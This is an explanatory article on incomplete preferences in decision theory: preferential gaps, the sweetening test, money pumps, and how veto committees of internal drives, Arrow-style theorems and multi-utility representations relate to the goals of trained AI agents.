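# Veto committees of drives and incomplete preferences in trained agents

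## What does it mean for an agent to have incomplete preferences?

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and values, mostly assumes that no such pairs exist. Its standard agent has a utility function, which gives every option a number, and chooses the option with the highest number. Many ordinary choices don't fit this model well. Someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist may find neither career better, and a slightly higher salary at the law firm may not change that.

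In the essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who researches how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (AI alignment), described a kind of agent with incomplete preferences. It works like a committee of internal drives, each of which can block changes that go against it. Wentworth argued that such an agent's preferences contain gaps but no contradictions.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

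An agent *weakly prefers* option A to option B, written A ≽ B, when it considers A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines the other relations in terms of weak preference. The agent *strictly prefers* A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is *indifferent* between them, written A ~ B, when both hold. It has a *preferential gap* between them when neither holds.

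| | B ≽ A holds | B ≽ A fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A ≽ B holds** | indifference | strict preference for A |
| **A ≽ B fails** | strict preference for B | preferential gap |

Preferences are *complete* when, for every pair of options A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. They are *transitive* when A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C.

Whether an agent can have incomplete preferences depends on what a preference is. Many economists hold roughly that it is nothing more than a disposition to choose. An agent facing two options has to do something, even if it only tosses a coin, so on this view every agent that must choose automatically has complete preferences. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and it is much less obvious that an agent has a judgement about every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two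 more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A person forced to pick will pick, but the pick need not express any ranking, and the same person may pick differently next week. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that such a person will look irrational to a machine that learns from those choices and assumes completeness.

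Some gaps in an agent's preferences exist only because the agent has not thought them through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a chooser with five objects who knows which one is best but has never ranked the other four. A little reflection might complete the ranking, perhaps in only one possible way. Other gaps survive any amount of reflection because the options differ in respects that the agent cannot put on one scale. The encyclopedia's example is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza compared with the extinction of the giant panda. The gaps in the preferences of Wentworth's committee are of this second kind, with no hidden ranking behind them.

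### The sweetening test

An agent with a preference gap between two options and an agent that is indifferent between them both lack a strict preference. The usual way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly and check whether the agent now prefers it.

An agent that cares only about money has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If a bill is added to one pot, the agent prefers that pot, and if a bill is removed, it prefers the other. The original pots were tied, and making either option better or worse breaks a tie. Another agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album. It prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, yet it may still have no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album. If so, the agent has a gap in its preferences between the egg and the album, rather than a tie.

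The reasoning uses only transitivity. Let A⁺ be the improved version of A, so that A⁺ ≻ A, and suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B. Then A⁺ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A⁺ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A⁺, then A, which is at least as good as B, would be at least as good as A⁺, contradicting A⁺ ≻ A. The agent must therefore strictly prefer A⁺ to B, so an agent with transitive preferences that lacks this preference is not indifferent between A and B.

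Philosophers call this the Small Improvement Argument, a name from Ruth Chang. The lawyer and the clarinettist come from Joseph Raz, who used them in 1986 to make the same point about value. R. Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. The terms "sweetening" and "souring" are from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A sweetening of an option is the same option but certainly better in one respect the agent cares about, and a souring is the same option but certainly worse in one such respect.

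The size of the sweetening matters. Adding a million dollars to the egg would probably make even an agent with a wide gap in its preferences prefer that option, so a preference for the sweetened option does not prove that the agent was indifferent between the original two. A smaller sweetening might have left it without a preference. The test is informative mainly when the agent plainly values the improvement but still has no preference between the options.

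Critics reply that the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist shows only ignorance or vagueness. The chooser may not know whether one career is better or the two are equal, or the phrase "at least as good" may have no sharp boundary here. Vagueness is hard to rule out. Ignorance is a weaker explanation if the agent is supposed to be a utility maximizer, because a maximizer that was unsure how good each career is would still work out a probability-weighted average for each. If the averages were equal, a slightly higher salary in one career would make the maximizer prefer it.

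A record of how often an agent picks each option may not show whether its preferences are incomplete. An agent that picks each of two options half the time could be indifferent between them, uncertain which is better, or subject to a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes this point against proposals to detect hard choices from how evenly an AI system spreads its probability over the options, since all three conditions can produce an even spread.

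### Four pizzas and the missing utility function

A small menu makes the structure easier to see. Describe each pizza by two numbers, the amount of pepperoni and the amount of mushroom:

- small pepperoni, (1,0)
- large pepperoni, (2,0)
- small mushroom, (0,1)
- large mushroom, (0,2)

The agent prefers the large pepperoni to the small pepperoni and the large mushroom to the small mushroom. It has no preference between a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza, whatever their sizes. It therefore ranks two of the six possible pairs and leaves four unranked. The sweetening test shows that the unranked pairs are gaps. For example, the agent has no preference between the small pepperoni (1,0) and the small mushroom (0,1). Sweetening the pepperoni pizza to (2,0) gives the agent an option it prefers to (1,0), but it still does not prefer that option to (0,1).

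The example includes sizes because the sweetening test cannot distinguish a preference gap from indifference on Wentworth's original menu, which had plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and a pizza with both toppings. The only improvement on pepperoni there is the pizza with both toppings, which the agent also prefers to mushroom. The agent's trades do reveal the difference on that menu. An indifferent agent will swap pepperoni for mushroom and back again as long as swapping is free, whereas Wentworth's agent keeps whichever it has.

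No utility function can represent the preferences of the agent with the four pizzas. A function u represents a set of preferences when u(A) ≥ u(B) holds exactly when A ≽ B does. Since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, a function that assigns a number to every pizza ranks every pair, but this agent leaves four pairs unranked. Giving unranked pizzas the same number doesn't solve the problem. Both (1,0) and (2,0) would then have the same number as (0,1), which would make the small and large pepperoni equal, but the agent prefers the large one. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a later essay by Wentworth and David Lorell, makes the same argument with mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni.

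It is a theorem that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Such a function records only the order of the options. Standard expected utility theory also covers gambles, so that an agent can compare a chance of one pizza with the certainty of another. It still requires completeness and adds further conditions.

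We can still use a weaker kind of function, which gives A a higher number than B whenever the agent prefers A to B, if we ignore what the numbers imply about other pairs. For the four pizzas, there are six ways to rank each large pizza above the small one with the same topping. All six rankings match the agent's two preferences, but the order of every other pair varies between rankings. For example, one ranking puts both pepperoni pizzas above both mushroom pizzas, and another puts them below. Wentworth calls such a function a weak utility function, and objects that using one treats the choice between pepperoni and mushroom as an existing preference that nobody has yet discovered.

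### Cycles and the money pump

A gap is a missing comparison, while a *cycle* is a set of comparisons that leads back to its starting point, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles violate transitivity, but they can arise more easily than one might expect. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not one. The drinker prefers more sugar when the difference is noticeable and less when it isn't, so they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

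The standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer offers her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. She accepts each offer and ends up with the stamp she came in with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can then repeat the trades. The argument assumes that each preference is strong enough to be worth some fee, however often she has paid before.

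A collector who knows all three offers beforehand can avoid this version by reasoning backward. If she ever holds B, she will pay to get A back, so trading C for B would leave her with A minus some money. She prefers C to that, so she takes C and stops. Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. In the stamp example, the dealer first offers to end all business for a small fee, with the collector keeping A. If she declines, he offers B for A, and if she declines that too, he offers C for A. Any swap she accepts ends the dealing. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. Foreseeing this, she would take B at the offer before, since she prefers B to C. Her first decision is therefore between A minus a small fee and B, and she pays the fee. If she had refused every offer, she would have kept A without paying.

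The agent with the four pizzas avoids this problem because its two preferences, each for a large pizza over a small one, don't form a loop. Philosophers have also built money pumps against agents with gaps in their preferences, but these need extra assumptions about what an agent does when it has no preference.

### Drives as a modelling device

The pairs of numbers can also represent the utilities of two drives inside the agent, where one drive's utility is the amount of pepperoni and the other's is the amount of mushroom. Suppose the agent accepts a change only if it lowers neither drive's utility and raises at least one. The drives then form a two-member veto committee, which has the same preferences over the four pizzas as those above.

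A *drive*, or committee member, is one internal tendency of an agent, modeled as having its own utility function. It need not match any physical part. Architects comparing designs for a building may rank them one way by cost and another way by fire safety, without treating fire safety as a separate agent. Wentworth likewise treats the committee as a black box and asks what pattern of choices it produces. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) similarly explain a language model's choices by several rankings at once, and claim only that the model behaves as if it had them.

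For trained AI, the question is whether a single function fitted to a system's choices can describe its goals. Many writers on AI risk have argued that a capable agent must maximize one utility function, since any other agent would throw away things it values. If they are right, researchers can treat the fitted function as the agent's goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted such functions to the choices of 23 language models, which had to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written descriptions of possible states of the world and could reply only "A" or "B". They took greater decisiveness in larger models as a sign that preferences were becoming complete, but a model limited to those two replies cannot report a gap in its preferences. If a capable agent can also be a stable veto committee, the fitted function may fill such gaps with numbers that correspond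 to nothing in the agent, and predict trades that the agent would refuse. Chawla and colleagues found patterns of choice in seven language models that no single ranking with random noise can produce, though a model could have several rankings without each one holding a veto. Whether a veto committee would be stable is disputed. Wentworth, who once thought it could be, now argues with Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members would do better by making deals that close the gaps.

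## Why does a committee with vetoes have gaps but no cycles?

A veto committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it and at least one gains. A series of such changes can't lead back to its starting point, because at least one member would have to be better off than at the start. The same rule leaves gaps in the committee's preferences, since two members who disagree about a pair of options each block the swap in one direction.

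In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth calls preferences consistent if they have no cycles, so every veto committee has consistent preferences. Wentworth also makes the stronger claim that any set of consistent preferences can be represented by some veto committee.

### Two members and four pizzas

Take the committee of a pepperoni lover and a mushroom lover again. Some of the swaps between the four pizzas look like this:

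| Swap | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| small pepperoni → large pepperoni | +1 | 0 | accepted |
| small mushroom → large mushroom | 0 | +1 | accepted |
| small pepperoni → small mushroom | −1 | +1 | vetoed |
| small pepperoni → large mushroom | −1 | +2 | vetoed |
| large mushroom → large pepperoni | +2 | −2 | vetoed |

The committee accepts only the first two of the twelve possible swaps. The two reverse swaps and the eight swaps between toppings each give a member less of its own topping, and they fail no matter how much another member gains. In the fourth row, for example, the swap fails because the pepperoni lover loses one unit, even though the mushroom lover gains two.

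The rule determines whether the committee leaves its status quo, the option it holds now, but not which change it makes when several would pass. On Wentworth's original menu, a committee holding a plain cheese pizza would accept either pepperoni or mushroom. If it is offered pepperoni first, it accepts and then refuses mushroom. If it is offered mushroom first, it accepts and keeps the mushroom pizza. Its final pizza depends on the order of the offers, even though its preferences are the same in both cases.

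### The proof

Let the members have utility functions u₁, …, uₙ. The committee weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when uᵢ(A) ≥ uᵢ(B) for every member i. This preference is strict when at least one of the inequalities is strict.

The relation is transitive because each member's utility is a number. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then uᵢ(A) ≥ uᵢ(B) ≥ uᵢ(C) for every member, so A ≽ C.

To see why strict preferences can't form a cycle, add up the members' utilities:

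S(A) = u₁(A) + u₂(A) + … + uₙ(A)

Every change the committee accepts raises S, because no term falls and at least one rises. Accepted changes therefore can't form a loop, since a loop would return to the option where it began, and S would have its original value there. This argument depends on the requirement that at least one member gain from each change. Without it, the committee could swap back and forth forever between two options that every member values equally, since no member would lose.

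S rises with every change the committee accepts, but also with some changes it refuses. For example, the committee refuses to swap the small pepperoni pizza for the large mushroom one, although the swap would raise S from 1 to 2. S is therefore a weak utility function in Wentworth's sense.

A ≽ B fails when some member strictly prefers B, and B ≽ A fails when some member strictly prefers A. The committee's preferences therefore have gaps at exactly those pairs on which two members have opposite strict preferences. Larger committees are likely to have more gaps. If the members' rankings were random and independent, two members would on average agree on half of all pairs, and ten members would all agree on only one pair in 512.

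### Majority votes and weighted sums

Having several drives doesn't by itself produce gaps. Other rules applied to the same kind of members give quite different results. Suppose three members rank three pizzas as follows, and the agent makes any swap that a majority supports:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | pepperoni | mushroom | olive |
| Second member | mushroom | olive | pepperoni |
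| Third member | olive | pepperoni | mushroom |

The first and third members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The first and second prefer mushroom to olive, and the second and third prefer olive to pepperoni. The majority therefore has a preference about every pair, but its preferences run in a circle, known as Condorcet's cycle. A trader could swap the agent's pepperoni pizza for olive, then mushroom, then pepperoni again, and charge a small fee each time. Under the veto rule, the first member would block the swap to olive, the third the swap to mushroom, and the second the swap back to pepperoni.

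Requiring a larger majority still allows cycles if there are enough options. Suppose n members rank n options using the same circular list, each with a different starting point, as in the table. Every member then prefers each option to the next one on the list, except the member whose list starts with that next option. Each step around the circle therefore has the support of n − 1 of the n members. With a hundred members and a hundred options, even a rule that requires 99 votes can produce a cycle. Among rules that count votes in this way, only unanimity avoids cycles for any number of options.

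A weighted-sum utility avoids both cycles and gaps. It multiplies each member's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results, so every option gets one number. With a weight of 3 for pepperoni and 2 for mushroom, the large pepperoni pizza scores 6, the large mushroom 4, the small pepperoni 3 and the small mushroom 2. An agent with these weights would trade a small pepperoni pizza for a large mushroom one. If the weight on pepperoni rises to 5, the small pepperoni pizza scores 5 and the agent keeps it. Both sets of weights respect the committee's two preferences but fill its gaps differently. Choosing between them requires knowing how much the mushroom lover must gain to make up for a given loss to the pepperoni lover, which the members' separate preferences don't specify.

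### Why consistent groups end up with vetoes

Economists have studied such rules since Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow asked which procedures can turn the preferences of several people into a single ranking for the group (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). He required that the procedure work whatever rankings the people have, that the group prefer A to B if everyone does, and that the group's ranking of A and B depend only on how its members rank those two. With three or more options, the only procedure that meets these conditions and always gives a complete and transitive ranking is to let one person dictate.

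*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) keeps the three conditions and transitivity but drops completeness, and shows that there must then be a group of veto holders. Whenever they all strictly prefer A to B, so does the whole committee, and whenever two of them have opposite strict preferences, the committee leaves the pair unranked. The group can have just one member, who is then a dictator, but if it has two or more, the committee has gaps.

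In the proof, a group is decisive if the committee prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does. All the members together are decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group. Suppose some people in it prefer x to y, others in it don't, and the committee ranks y at least as high as x. Add a third option, w. Let the people who prefer x to y rank w between the two, let the rest of the decisive group rank w below both, and let everyone outside the group rank w on top. Everyone in the decisive group prefers x to w, so the committee does too, and by transitivity it also prefers y to w. But the only people who prefer y to w are those in the decisive group who did not prefer x to y. The committee has sided with them against everyone else, and under Arrow's conditions a group that prevails in this way on one pair is decisive for every pair. This contradicts the original group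 being the smallest. So the committee can't rank y at least as high as x, which means that anyone in the decisive group who prefers x can block y.

If the procedure must also treat all members alike, everyone holds a veto. Weymark proved that if the committee must also prefer A to B whenever somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B, the only possible rule is the veto committee's, under which the committee weakly prefers A to B exactly when every member does. Weymark notes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking many pairs.

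Keeping completeness and giving up part of transitivity also leads to vetoes. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict preference must be transitive, there is again a group of veto holders, but the committee treats the options they disagree about as tied. On the four pizzas, the small mushroom would then tie with both pepperoni pizzas, although the committee prefers the large pepperoni to the small one. Blair and Pollak (1982) required only that the group's preferences contain no cycles. When there are more options than members, some member must still be able to veto a minimum number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows, the share of all pairs that some member can veto approaches one.

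These theorems cover procedures that must work for every possible set of members' rankings. An agent has one particular set of drives, and a majority vote among them might never produce a cycle. The theorems also assume that nobody can compare the strength of one member's preferences with another's. Weymark notes that measuring each member's utility on its own scale doesn't change the result. A weighted sum avoids this result by putting all the members' utilities on one scale.

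### From preferences back to a committee

Conversely, any transitive preferences without cycles over a finite set of options are exactly the preferences of some veto committee. That committee has one member for each complete ranking that respects all the agent's preferences, so its members agree on every pair the agent ranks. If the agent leaves A and B unranked, adding a preference for A over B creates no cycle, because a cycle would require the agent to already prefer B to A. So at least one member ranks A above B and, by the same reasoning, at least one ranks B above A. Those members disagree, so the committee also leaves the pair unranked. Options between which the agent is indifferent can count as one option.

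The construction relies on the definition of preference in *Why Subagents?*, where an agent prefers B to A if a chain of preferences leads from A to B. This definition makes preferences transitive automatically. An agent might trade A for B and B for C, but refuse to trade A directly for C. By Wentworth's definition, it still prefers C to A, and the matching committee would accept the direct trade. The converse therefore covers this agent's preferences as Wentworth defines them, but not all of its choices.

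Most of the members in this construction are unnecessary. The smallest number of rankings that still works is the *order dimension* of the preferences. For the four pizzas it is 2, and these two rankings are enough:

- large pepperoni, small pepperoni, large mushroom, small mushroom
- large mushroom, small mushroom, large pepperoni, small pepperoni

The committee members agree only that each large pizza is better than the small one with the same topping. A single ranking would leave no gaps, so the committee needs at least two members.

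An example of dimension 3 needs a third topping, olives. The menu has three pizzas with one topping and three with two. The agent prefers a two-topping pizza to a one-topping pizza if the first includes the second's topping, and has no preference between any other pair. For example, it prefers pepperoni and mushroom to pepperoni alone, but has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushroom with olives. A committee of three members, each wanting a different topping, reproduces these preferences.

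A committee needs at least three members to refuse all three of these swaps: pepperoni for mushroom with olives, mushroom for pepperoni with olives, and olives for pepperoni with mushroom. To veto a swap, a member must rank the current pizza above the one offered. Suppose one member vetoed the first two swaps. It would rank pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives, which it must rank at least as high as mushroom alone. It would also rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, which it must rank at least as high as pepperoni alone. It would then rank pepperoni alone above itself, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any other two of the swaps.

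The same pattern works with more toppings. With ten toppings, the menu has ten pizzas with a single topping and ten with all toppings but one, and these twenty options require a committee of ten. No preferences over four or more options require a committee larger than half the number of options.

The size of the committee depends more on the structure of the preferences than on the number of options. A world that can vary in 300 yes-or-no respects has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical agent could contain a committee that grew in proportion to the number of states. But an agent that wants a "yes" in each respect, and won't trade one for another, needs only 300 members. Randomly generated preferences can need even fewer. One way to generate them is to put the states in a random order, let the agent compare each pair directly with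 a probability of one half, and then add whatever follows by transitivity. The known formula for very large sets of this kind suggests around 17 to 20 members for 2³⁰⁰ states. Real preferences are unlikely to be random, so this figure shows only that a huge number of options doesn't have to mean a huge committee. Finding the smallest committee can still be hard, because there is a fast way to check whether two members are enough, but nobody knows a fast way to check for three or more.

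Wentworth also applies the converse to agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their present position. In the essay's example, someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These contradict each other as preferences over cities, so Wentworth splits New York into two states, "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia". No move leads directly from one to the other, so the agent has a gap between them, and a committee can represent its preferences over the more detailed states. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where the hidden part of the state is the distribution of wealth among the traders.

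Splitting states in this way can make consistency too easy. If each state records the agent's whole history, no agent can have a cycle, because it can never return to an earlier state. Even the stamp collector who paid 30 cents to get her own stamp back would count as consistent, because "stamp A before any trades" and "stamp A after three trades" would be different states. The absence of cycles is a sign that an agent isn't wasting resources only if the states leave out this kind of record of past trades.

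### Gambles and uncertainty

*Why Subagents?* deals only with guaranteed outcomes, not lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. A member judges a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the committee holds a small pepperoni pizza, and someone offers a coin flip between a large pepperoni and a large mushroom. Accepting leaves the pepperoni lover's expected amount of pepperoni at one unit and raises the mushroom lover's expected amount of mushroom from zero to one. The committee therefore accepts the coin flip, although it would refuse a guaranteed large mushroom pizza.

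Aumann (1962) gave the first systematic theory of such preferences in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a rule for how an agent ought to choose. As Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Aumann's theory gives a single utility function rather than a committee. This function agrees with the agent's preferences in one direction, as the sum S does above. The agent never prefers another available option to one that maximizes the function, but the function doesn't show where the gaps are. In a correction to the 1962 paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of its theorems was false as stated, although it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

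The committee itself appears in a theorem that Shapley and Baucells proved in 1998 and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state it for a finite set of outcomes. The agent's preferences over lotteries must be transitive, and the agent must regard each lottery as at least as good as itself. They must also satisfy *independence*, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The last condition is continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities shift slightly. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

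p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where each sum runs over all outcomes x. Each function in U acts as a member with a veto, and the preferences are complete if and only if a single function is enough. Evren likewise compares such an agent to a coalition of distinct individuals who act by unanimity.

Evren points out that U may have to be infinite even when there are finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no suitable set. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) proved in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that some preferences satisfy independence and a standard continuity condition, yet no set of expected-utility functions reproduces them. This can happen only when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions.

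Choices between lotteries reveal more about the members than choices between guaranteed outcomes do. With the four pizzas alone, a mushroom lover who ignores pepperoni is indistinguishable from one who uses the amount of pepperoni to break ties. With lotteries, the two can lead to different choices, because the second will give up a little mushroom for enough pepperoni. According to Danan and colleagues, preferences over lotteries determine U except for changes that don't affect any decision. One such change is adding a member whose utility is a weighted sum of the others'. For example, a third member that wanted as much total topping as possible would approve anything the first two approved, so it would never cast a deciding veto.

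Danan and colleagues also restate a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If the members and the agent all have complete expected-utility preferences, and the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever all its members do, then the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Under these conditions, an agent without gaps must have a fixed exchange rate between its drives.

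In intermediate cases, the agent has a range of exchange rates. Suppose an agent treats a unit of pepperoni as worth somewhere between two-thirds of a unit of mushroom and one and a half units, and accepts a swap only if it is an improvement at every rate in the range. It will swap a small pepperoni pizza for a large mushroom one, because the small pizza is worth at most one and a half units of mushroom. It will also swap a small mushroom for a large pepperoni. Two gaps remain, between the two small pizzas and between the two large ones. This agent is also a veto committee, but both members care about both toppings.

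In many real decisions, nobody knows the probabilities, and committee members may differ in their beliefs as well as in what they want. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) studies this case with finitely many outcomes and states of the world. Dropping completeness and the requirement that values stay the same across states leaves a set of functions, each of which may value an outcome differently in different states. Restoring that requirement in its usual form guarantees only that at least one function in the set separates into a probability for each state and a fixed utility for each outcome. Nau had to strengthen the requirement to get a set made up entirely of such pairs, each of which describes a Bayesian agent.

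This comes close to a conjecture at the end of *Why Subagents?*. Wentworth suggested that, under uncertainty, a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers could represent any path-dependent system that can't be exploited, and called the question a wide-open problem. Nau's theorem supplies such a committee for finite problems, but it assumes axioms such as independence. Wentworth wanted to start from the assumption that the system can't be exploited, so someone would still have to show that an agent with gaps can be exploited if it violates the axioms. Nau's theorem also describes one fixed set of preferences, with no hidden state that changes as the agent acts.

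### Committees that exist only on paper

The converse applies to every agent with suitable preferences, whatever produced them, so it can't show that the agent contains a committee. A program could store a list of two permitted swaps, from each small pizza to the large one with the same topping, and refuse everything else. It would behave exactly like the committee of the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover without containing either of them. *Why Subagents?* offers the result as a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many inner agents that negotiate with one another. The result supports a weaker claim, that a committee could describe people's choices if their preferences contain no cycles.

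Gaps can also come from ignorance. A household robot that orders pizza might have only one goal, to please its owner, but not know whether the owner cares about pepperoni or mushroom. Suppose it accepts a swap only if the owner would lose nothing on either hypothesis and gain on at least one, whereas an ordinary utility maximizer would average over the hypotheses. The robot then makes the same swaps as the two-member committee, but its "members" are guesses about one person. Learning that the owner only likes pepperoni would close its gaps, but would not change two drives of its own.

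Limited computation can have a similar effect. A program might compare two amounts of the same topping quickly but need much longer to compare different toppings. If it keeps what it has whenever it runs out of time, its refusals would look like vetoes, but a faster processor would let it finish the comparisons.

More information or time can therefore help to tell these agents apart, but a record of their choices may not. Similarly, Nau points out that even if a single decision maker's choices satisfy all the usual axioms, we can't tell from those choices how much they depend on beliefs and how much on values that vary with the state of the world.

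How the gaps might close also depends on what causes them. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that members would make deals, which applies most easily to drives that can influence what the agent does. The robot's two hypotheses can't bargain with each other. The robot might still replace its rule with a plan that does better under both hypotheses, but it would need its own reason to look for one.

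## Can a veto committee be exploited, and what does it lose?

No series of trades can leave a veto committee with something worse than it started with, but the committee also refuses some swaps that would have led to an improvement. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two senses of efficiency in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). A system is weakly efficient if nobody can pump money out of it, and strongly efficient if it also takes every certain gain, so a veto committee is only weakly efficient.

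### Why trades never leave the committee worse off

An agent suffers a sure loss when it ends up with something it ranks below an option it could certainly have kept. Suppose a committee starts with option X₀ and accepts a series of swaps that give it X₁, then X₂, and so on up to Xₖ. No member approves a swap that lowers its utility, so for every member i,

uᵢ(X₀) ≤ uᵢ(X₁) ≤ … ≤ uᵢ(Xₖ).

If Xₖ were worse than X₀, at least one member's utility would be lower at the end than at the start, which contradicts this chain. The chain also holds from any later option onward, so the committee never ends up with something worse than an option it held earlier. Accepted swaps can't form a loop either, so with four pizzas the committee can make at most three swaps, and fewer if the members disagree.

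A fee is part of the swap, so if the trader asks for ten cents, any member that cares about money vetoes the swap unless it gains something worth at least ten cents to it.

This proof holds for any offers in any order. The committee doesn't have to predict anything or remember its earlier trades. The stamp collector with cyclic preferences, by contrast, could foresee every offer and still pay a fee to keep her own stamp.

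The proof assumes that the committee can always keep what it has. If someone takes its pizza away and makes it choose between a small pepperoni and a small mushroom, the veto rule doesn't determine which it takes. The proof also assumes that the members' utilities stay the same. A member that loves pepperoni but temporarily loses its appetite could let the pepperoni go for nothing and want it back an hour later.

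A gamble can leave a member of the committee worse off. If the committee swaps its small pepperoni pizza for the coin flip between a large pepperoni and a large mushroom, and mushroom comes up, the pepperoni lover loses its one unit. But no member approves a gamble that lowers its expected utility, so no series of gambles can guarantee that a member ends up worse off. A trader with inside information could still profit by offering only bets that the committee will lose. Gustafsson sets such cases aside because losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrational preferences.

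### The money pump against incomplete preferences

The veto rule is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. An agent with a gap between two options might instead pick either one arbitrarily, and a trader can sometimes profit from that. Ruth Chang suggested a suitable series of offers in 1997, and Gustafsson examines it in detail. In the pizza version, the agent holds a large pepperoni pizza and knows in advance that it will face these choices:

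- Refuse to swap the large pepperoni for a small mushroom, and keep the large pepperoni.
- Accept the small mushroom, and then receive an offer of a small pepperoni.
  - Refuse the second swap, and keep the small mushroom.
  - Accept the second swap, and end with the small pepperoni.

The agent lacks a preference between pepperoni and mushroom, so its preferences allow either swap. But if it accepts both, it ends with a small pepperoni pizza when it could have kept a large one. An agent that tossed a fair coin whenever it lacked a preference would accept both swaps a quarter of the time, even though it knew both offers beforehand.

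An agent that was indifferent between the large pepperoni and the small mushroom would be safe because, by the reasoning behind the sweetening test, it would prefer the small mushroom to the small pepperoni and refuse the second swap. The veto committee is instead safe because the pepperoni lover would go from two units to none in the first swap, so it vetoes that swap and the second is never offered.

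A trader can't rely on this scheme. The agent may accept the first swap and refuse the second. The trader would then have exchanged a small mushroom for a large pepperoni. Gustafsson calls such a money pump *non-forcing*, because the agent's preferences allow each step without requiring it. Gustafsson builds a second, forcing pump to show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson concludes that the agent's mistake was to accept the first swap. The second is blameless because, by the time it is offered, the large pepperoni is gone and the agent doesn't prefer the small mushroom it holds to the small pepperoni. This leads to a rule of precaution: an agent shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that could leave it with a worse version of that option, unless it prefers the alternative at that later choice to the original.

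The rule protects the agent from Chang's pump, but a trader can still exploit the rule. Suppose the agent now holds an extra-large pepperoni pizza, (3,0), and knows that it will receive up to four offers. The offers stop once it accepts a swap.

1. A large pepperoni
2. A small pepperoni
3. A large mushroom
4. A small mushroom

The agent reasons backward from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, it has no preference between the small mushroom and the extra-large pepperoni, so it might take either.
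- Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving it with a small mushroom instead of a large one. The other possible result, the extra-large pepperoni, is not something it prefers to the large mushroom. The rule of precaution tells it to accept the large mushroom.
- At the second offer, the choice is in effect between the small pepperoni and the large mushroom, and it might take either.
- Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving it with a small pepperoni instead of a large one, again with no prospect of anything it prefers to the large one. Precaution tells it to accept.

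The agent gives up an extra-large pepperoni for a large one, although it could have kept the extra-large pizza by refusing all four offers.

The veto committee refuses all four offers, since each would leave the pepperoni lover with less. It would keep the extra-large pepperoni at the fourth offer, so refusing the third carries no risk that would call for precaution. Gustafsson's pump therefore works against agents that might pick either option across a gap, but not against agents that reliably keep what they have.

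Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes that preferences are complete, and the arguments for the other conditions of expected utility theory rely on both completeness and transitivity. So if an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, the series of arguments that rational agents maximize expected utility fails at its first step, the argument for completeness.

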